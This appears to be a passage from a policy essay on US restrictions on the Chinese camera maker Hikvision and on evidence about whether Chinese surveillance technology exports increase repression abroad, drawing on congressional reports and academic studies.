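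The investment ban seems to have worked for the companies it named. In 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP found no American fund money in companies directly on the investment blacklist, but it found $2.9 billion in their subsidiaries and affiliates, which the ban didn't cover. Dahua, a rival camera maker on the Entity List for much the same conduct as Hikvision, wasn't on the investment blacklist and still had $46 million of American money. In all, the committee counted $6.5 billion in 63 companies that US agencies had flagged. More than $5.3 billion of it was in companies with military ties. About $400 million was in companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, so a small part of the total was tied to the repression that Rogin emphasised.

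Policy had thus moved a long way towards what Rogin wanted. In July 2020 the Treasury had also imposed Global Magnitsky sanctions on Chen Quanguo, whom Rogin had named as an obvious target in 2018. But none of this is evidence that his columns caused the policy, since others with more power wanted the same things. Rubio's letter prompted the 2019 column, and O'Brien worked in the White House. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Investors Are Funding Malign PRC Companies on Major Indices* makes nearly the same argument about index funds as Rogin. Gallagher (2023), the Republican congressman who then chaired the select committee, also made it in the Post.

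### The Thrift Savings Plan

The fight over index funds lasted longest at the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement program for federal employees and members of the armed forces. In 2017 its board decided to move its international fund, then worth almost $50 billion, to an MSCI index that included China, according to The Hill. The fund had followed an older index of developed markets that included Hong Kong but not mainland China. The board's consultant, Aon Hewitt, had advised that a broader index would spread risk and raise returns, according to WITA's *Chinese Investment Pits Wall Street Against Washington*.

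Members of both parties in Congress objected, but in November 2019 the board voted to go ahead. *Retirement funds for federal military retirees may soon be investing in China* reports the board's argument that the savings belonged to the plan's members, not the government, and that members should have the same choices as private savers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dollars Invested in the TSP Will Now Benefit Our Foreign Adversary* calls the decision "indefensible" because soldiers' savings would go to companies that made weapons for use against those same soldiers.

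On 11 May 2020 the Trump administration asked the board to cancel the plan, and two days later the board postponed it. Matthews Asia's *Federal employees may lose option to invest in China* argued that excluding China would hurt savers and achieve nothing, because American investors held only about 2 percent of the Chinese stock market. Matthews manages Asian funds, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, if its figure is right, American withdrawal alone could not hurt Chinese companies much.

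The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (2023) explained that August that the law required it to follow a broad, commonly recognised index and did not let it choose individual companies. It could not, for example, keep most Chinese shares and leave out Hikvision. In November 2023 it chose an MSCI index of shares from outside the United States that excludes both China and Hong Kong, and planned to make the change in 2024. The decision did not affect Hikvision, which MSCI had already dropped. Members can still invest in Chinese companies through a separate menu of mutual funds, as Robby Stephany Saunders complained on the website of an industry lobby group.

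### The dispute over the SDN list

By 2022 the United States had restricted Hikvision in several ways, but it had never used its harshest financial penalty, the SDN list.

| Measure | What it restricts | Use against Hikvision |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defence act | Purchases by federal agencies and their contractors | Named in the act |
| Entity List | Exports of US goods and technology to the company | Since October 2019 |
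| Investment ban | Americans' trading in its shares | Orders of 2020 and 2021 |
| Federal Communications Commission rules | Import and sale of its equipment in the United States | New models since 2022, older ones added in 2026 |
| SDN list | Nearly all dealings with the company, whose US assets the Treasury freezes | Proposed in 2022 and 2023 |

An SDN designation can affect business far outside the United States. A Brazilian shop that pays a listed company in dollars for cameras could break US law, because the payment passes through the American financial system. Banks usually avoid listed companies altogether.

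In May 2022 news organisations reported that the Biden administration was considering such a designation under the Global Magnitsky Act. Peterson (2022) argued for it in *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*, and wanted Washington and its allies to warn that other Chinese companies would follow if the surveillance in Xinjiang continued. In March 2023 Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent Biden a formal request that gave him 120 days to decide whether Hikvision qualified (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Meeks Require POTUS to Authorize Sanctions Against CCP Surveillance Company*). The police contracts that IPVM documented are probably the best evidence for their case, since they tie Hikvision to running surveillance systems as well as selling cameras.

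Bateman (2022), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argued against designating Hikvision in *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions*. He thought the company arguably had the worst human rights record of any well-known Chinese technology firm, but that a designation might destroy it, and he found hardly any precedent for one. China accounted for about 3 percent of the names on the SDN list, and most of those were there for dealing with other countries under sanctions. He thought Beijing would have to retaliate, perhaps by freezing an American company's assets. Congress would then demand the same sanctions on Dahua, SenseTime and others, and businesses might start cutting ties between the two countries before they were required to. He doubted that any of this would change policy in Xinjiang, and preferred tighter export controls on products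 such as business software, coordinated with other countries.

Peterson and Bateman both expected one designation to lead to more. Peterson thought this threat might make sanctions work, while Bateman saw it as the main danger. Bateman is persuasive on Xinjiang, because Beijing had already put up with years of foreign outrage. His predictions of retaliation are harder to judge, and he admitted that Beijing had so far been fairly cautious in answering American technology restrictions. He also leaves a moral question open, since a government may reasonably refuse to let its banks serve a company that helps run a system of mass detention, even if the detentions continue.

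The 120 days ran out in July 2023 without a designation. Hikvision's foreign sales since then make it very unlikely that the Treasury imposed one later.

### What the restrictions have achieved

Hikvision has done well since it went on the Entity List in 2019, when its revenue was about 58 billion yuan. Hikvision (2026) reported revenue of 92.51 billion yuan, or about $13 billion, for 2025. Profit rose 18.5 percent that year to 14.2 billion yuan, after falling 15.1 percent in 2024, according to Quartr's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. Hikvision earned 29 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad. Its sales grew by nearly 12 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

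These figures don't rule out an effect from the restrictions, since revenue barely grew in 2025 and the company might have sold much more without them. But slower spending by Chinese local governments could explain the stagnation just as well. Most of Hikvision's business is in China, where customers pay in yuan, so even an SDN listing, the harshest American sanction, would probably hurt its shops and distributors abroad more than its police contracts in Xinjiang.

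The China Project reported in 2023 that Hikvision cameras with Uyghur detection used chips from the American company Nvidia, and C4ADS found American technology still reaching Xinjiang's surveillance systems in 2024 and 2025. Export controls have therefore not kept American technology out of these systems, but the findings don't show how much of the supply is illegal, since buyers may hold old stock and some products fall outside the rules.

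The tightest new restrictions come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for sale in the United States. They have little to do with Xinjiang, because the FCC treats Hikvision as a security risk to Americans. In 2022 it stopped approving new Hikvision models. On 26 June 2026 it announced a wider import ban, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Mullick's *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports* (2026) noted that this ban covers older Hikvision products. Since 13 October the FCC has also barred devices that contain smart components from the companies on its security list. Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026) described the first use of that rule, against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter. Hikvision has challenged in court the FCC's power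 to withdraw existing approvals. At a hearing in October the judges "did not seem persuaded", according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

American allies have mostly limited their restrictions to government sites. Britain told government departments in November 2022 to stop installing Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites, and Australia began removing them from government premises in 2023. Canada went further in June 2025, ordering Hikvision to close its Canadian business on national security grounds.

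## Whether Chinese surveillance technology spreads authoritarian rule

Rogin's 2018 remarks about exported repression concerned critics' families and UN human rights norms, not sales of surveillance equipment. He wrote about those sales in a column on 27 June 2019, two weeks after his column on index funds.

In that column Rogin summarised a study of 13 countries by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. The column is mostly about debt, secret contracts and Chinese stakes in foreign media, with one sentence on surveillance technology. Rogin wrote that autocrats in countries such as Cambodia and Serbia already control information themselves, and that in return Beijing trains them in its model of government and sells them the "cyber and surveillance tools" it uses at home. He also quoted the institute's view that China's conduct, including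 its export of "authoritarian tools and practices", had the "undeniable effect" of eroding democratic norms in many countries. He gave no example of a government using Chinese equipment against anyone, and "undeniable" was a strong word, since hardly anyone had tried to measure the effect.

Scharre (2023) made the argument much more fully in *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called China's use of technology for repression a "profound threat to global freedoms" and said that democracies must push back and offer an alternative. The argument holds only if China sells the equipment widely, buyers use it for repression, and their countries become less free because of it.

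Rogin's 2018 claim about critics abroad doesn't depend on any of this. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Your Family Will Suffer* describes China hacking, watching and threatening Uyghurs who live in liberal democracies. Many other governments do such things too. Zenz and Tohti's *China Is Finding New Ways to Coerce Uyghurs Abroad* cites Freedom House's count of 54 governments that acted across borders to silence exiles between 2014 and 2025.

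### How many countries have bought it

Scharre said that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology. The figure comes from *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) by the political scientist Greitens, which counted only countries with a "platform", a system that combines police records, camera footage, number plates and other data for a command centre. The IJOP is broadly similar, but a platform could count without flagging people for investigation. The count excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras, so Scharre's looser wording probably understates how far Chinese equipment has spread.

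Other counts differ mainly because they count different things. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, covers agreements to buy "Safe City" systems from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that sells the most such platforms. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of deals from company announcements and news reports for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. Carter and Carter (2025) used records of Huawei's projects abroad for *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*.

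| Count | Countries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 52 | 73 Huawei Safe City agreements |
| Carter and Carter | 64 | Huawei projects of any kind, 2000 to 2017 |
| Greitens | At least 80 | Police platforms from any Chinese company, 2008 to 2019 |
| Beraja and colleagues | 83 | Chinese deals for surveillance AI, including sales to private buyers, 2008 to 2021 |
| Huawei's 2018 annual report | More than 100 | Countries and regions that its Safe City products serve |

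Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and it declined to give Greitens a list of the countries. She thought the true number lay between Huawei's figure and the lower ones from Western think tanks. All of these counts still support the claim that China sells the equipment widely.

Among the world's 100 largest economies, Beraja and colleagues found 238 Chinese export deals for surveillance AI and 211 American ones. China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. These figures don't show that China dominates the market, but its lead is clearer when the researchers compare surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China had a larger advantage in surveillance AI than any other exporter.

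It is less clear whether China sells mostly to autocrats. Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its use of Chinese platforms, and Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects after accounting for population, income and similar factors. Beraja and colleagues, however, found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its sales of other advanced exports. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 2 points to 42. They found no such bias in American exports.

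These findings are compatible because Huawei mostly sells telecommunications networks, which every country needs, while facial recognition is more obviously useful to a government that fears its own people. The bias is also small in absolute terms. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 surveillance deals with China, compared with 1.6 for the average mature democracy.

### What governments have done with it

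Uganda is among the best-documented cases. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador formally handed President Yoweri Museveni a system with 20 cameras at 10 points in the capital, Kampala. Carter and Carter quote a record of the project that compares the system to equipment that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Urumqi, Xinjiang.

By 2018 the Ugandan police were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's leading opponent. Carter and Carter, drawing partly on Wall Street Journal reporting, write that the police put spyware on Wine's phone and operated it with help from Huawei engineers. The engineers, who shared an office with the police, helped them intercept his encrypted messages and follow his movements. In 2019 the security forces ordered a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

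If the reporting is right, a Chinese company helped Uganda's government spy on its main rival. But the police needed spyware and skilled staff to do this, and the street cameras seem to have mattered little. Uganda had passed a law in 2010 allowing it to monitor private communications, before the cameras arrived, so it hardly got the idea from them.

The Chinese company ZTE helped Venezuela's government build a national "fatherland card" by supplying servers for the database and developing the card's payment application. The card records how people vote, which party they belong to, what they do on social media, and their finances and medical history. The government appears to use it to steer state resources to supporters and monitor dissidents. If so, it resembles the system for rating people's loyalty that Rogin described in Xinjiang.

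The same system can also have more than one use. Greitens notes that companies credit Chinese platforms with cutting crime in Ecuador, while critics say the authorities there used them for political surveillance, and both claims may be true.

Journalists look for abuses, so cases like these can't show what usually happens. To find out, Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries, worth about $1.6 billion in total. For each country that received a large enough project, they used countries without one to estimate how repression would have developed without Huawei. They fitted the estimate to at least five years of data from before the project began, then treated any later gap between the estimate and the actual record as Huawei's effect. They measured repression with ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts how often each government blocks websites, shuts down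 the internet, monitors social media and arrests people for political posts.

In autocracies, all four kinds of repression increased. On V-Dem's scale for blocking websites, a Huawei project worth at least $1 million raised an autocracy's score by about 0.4, or 18 percent of the gap between the average autocracy (0.94) and the average democracy (−1.28). Shutdowns and social media monitoring rose by similar amounts, and arrests by about half as much. The increases generally took a year or two to appear, perhaps because engineers had to install the equipment first.

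Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, but this doesn't show that Huawei's equipment is harmless there. Their estimates for social media monitoring are all positive and roughly half the size of those for autocracies, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Elected governments can also misuse the technology. In Zambia, security forces used Huawei's help to intercept journalists' messages and arrest the journalists.

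Experts who see a lot of Chinese activity in a country might assume that repression has grown. Carter and Carter tested for this by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, and found that neither had a similar effect on the ratings. The general growth of internet access didn't either. Because Huawei's contracts are secret, they couldn't tell which kinds of equipment were responsible. About 90 percent of the projects by value were in communications, a category that covers phone networks as well as surveillance equipment. The study is therefore good evidence that autocrats use Chinese technology for repression, but it offers little evidence about facial recognition in particular.

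### Whether countries become less free

Blocked websites and arrests are themselves losses of freedom. There is much less evidence for the larger claim that the equipment weakens elections and keeps autocrats in power.

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance technology in a year when unrest rose sharply (by one standard deviation). These governments weren't more likely to buy before the unrest began. The pattern didn't appear in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI. The measure of unrest is very broad, covering news reports of everything from expressions of disapproval to mass violence, but the timing suggests that governments buy the technology to deal with opposition.

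Beraja and colleagues compared the quality of elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies in the mid-2000s and around 2020. Elections deteriorated more in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. They suggest that the purchases and the worse elections may both come from a government's decision to tighten its control. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which fits that explanation. They don't conclude that the surveillance equipment caused the decline.

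Their results for American technology weaken the case for blaming China in particular. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest saw a decline in their elections of about the same size, although the estimate is less certain.

Another comparison comes closer to Scharre's fear. Of the 21 non-democracies and weak democracies that bought an above-average amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, only one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The difference is striking, but it amounts to four countries, and chance could easily produce it in so small a group.

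A government determined to crush protests would probably rig elections and buy cameras whether or not the cameras worked. So a convincing test would compare governments that were equally determined but had different access to the technology. Beraja and colleagues couldn't do this with their data.

The figures also predate the newest systems, since the Huawei records stop in 2017 and the AI deals in 2021. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025) warns of "city brains", which go beyond facial recognition cameras, and Fair Observer's *Beijing’s Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan* (2026) argues that the Taliban are now receiving Xinjiang's methods. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) went further, stating that China's exports of surveillance tools were helping oppressive regimes "consolidate power". That may be happening, but the available studies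 don't establish it.

### Willing buyers and other sellers

Critics say the argument overstates China's role. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, as were countries of strategic importance to Beijing. The decision is often up to a mayor or provincial governor who wants less crime and more investment before the next election. Huawei's telecommunications equipment can cost up to 30 percent less than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies.

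In 2018 the Philippine government agreed to a system of 12,000 cameras, costing close to $400 million and financed mostly by a Chinese state bank. The system was supposed to cut crime by 15 percent. But President Rodrigo Duterte was also running a drug war that opponents said had killed tens of thousands, and PBS reported that they feared the technology would strengthen government repression. Even when a government has good reasons for buying a surveillance system, it or a later government can still use it for repression.

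Democracies also sell surveillance technology. In a report cited by War on the Rocks, an American website on security, Steven Feldstein found that repressive governments rarely rely on one supplier. Saudi Arabia used China's Huawei, America's Google and Amazon, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC. In Beraja and colleagues' database, which started from Feldstein's research, China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies.

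The West plays an even larger role in supplying hacking tools, including spyware, which was central to the Ugandan case. Another War on the Rocks article cites a 2016 count of 528 companies in the surveillance industry, over 87 percent of them based in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that "intelligence-led policing", which Britain pioneered, inspired China's own move towards more intrusive surveillance.

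These objections rule out the claim that China pushes its system on reluctant countries. They are weaker against the claim that Chinese sales make repression easier. An autocrat who already wants cameras still benefits from a supplier that offers cheap equipment, a loan and engineers who will help spy on the opposition. American companies have also shown some restraint, with three of the 23 in Beraja and colleagues' data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) announcing limits on such sales.

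Scharre would reply that equipment is only part of what China exports. He is more worried by its laws and norms, which he calls the "social software" of digital authoritarianism. China has held training sessions on internet policy for officials from more than thirty countries, and Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam passed restrictive laws soon afterwards. In 2021 Zimbabwe adopted a cybersecurity law modelled on China's, which is fairly direct evidence of influence. The timing of the other laws is weaker evidence, because governments that want to control the internet are also the most likely to send officials to Beijing for training.

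Writers also disagree about China's motives. CNAS's *Stemming the Flow* (2021), from Scharre's think tank, calls the exports a deliberate strategy to help foreign governments copy China's way of governing. *China’s Threat to Global Democracy* also argues that ideology drives Beijing's foreign policy, against a China specialist who denies that Beijing has any grand strategy to spread autocracy. Greitens argues more persuasively that the effects matter more than the intent. Bobi Wine suffered the same harm even if Huawei's engineers were trying to please a customer rather than serve the Party.

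### What democracies could do

Rogin's own proposals on this subject were mild. In the June 2019 column, he endorsed the International Republican Institute's advice to tell people in vulnerable countries about China's practices and strengthen those countries' democratic institutions. He added that the United States shouldn't try to halt China's rise or force countries to choose sides.

Carter and Carter's results give this approach some support. Democracies with active civil societies, independent media and working courts were less likely than other democracies to use Huawei's technology for repression. Their main example is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. After its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he disbanded it. Carter and Carter don't show that the unit used Huawei equipment,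 but the case does show that courts and prosecutors can act against official spying.

Greitens also recommends export controls, sanctions and investment restrictions, preferably coordinated with other democracies. The United States already uses all three against some Chinese surveillance companies, but these measures can't stop Huawei from selling a finished system to Uganda. She adds that Washington needs to offer something better, because a warning about Beijing won't satisfy a mayor who has a crime problem.

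Technical standards are a less visible part of the contest. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets standards that many countries follow. By late 2019, Chinese companies had made the only proposals to the agency on surveillance technology since 2016, and it had approved half of them. Scharre cites leaked draft standards for facial recognition that included storing a person's race in a database, much like the Chinese police standards that Hikvision helped to write. Democracies could oppose such rules by taking part in the meetings and proposing their own. This seems one of the easiest remedies, though police could still misuse a system that met a better standard.

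Autocrats can buy surveillance technology from several countries, so rules for all exporters would address the problem more directly. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, described the surveillance trade as a "free for all" and called for global standards to limit both exports and domestic use. China would have little reason to agree to such standards, but democracies could begin with their own companies. The evidence on American surveillance AI and Western spyware suggests that this would be worthwhile even if China refused.

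Human Rights Watch (2021) argues that Washington can offer a real alternative only if it "first gets its own house in order". It wants the United States to reform its national security surveillance laws and regulate how American companies collect, analyse and share personal data. It is hard to know whether foreign governments would follow the example, but the reforms would protect Americans better either way.
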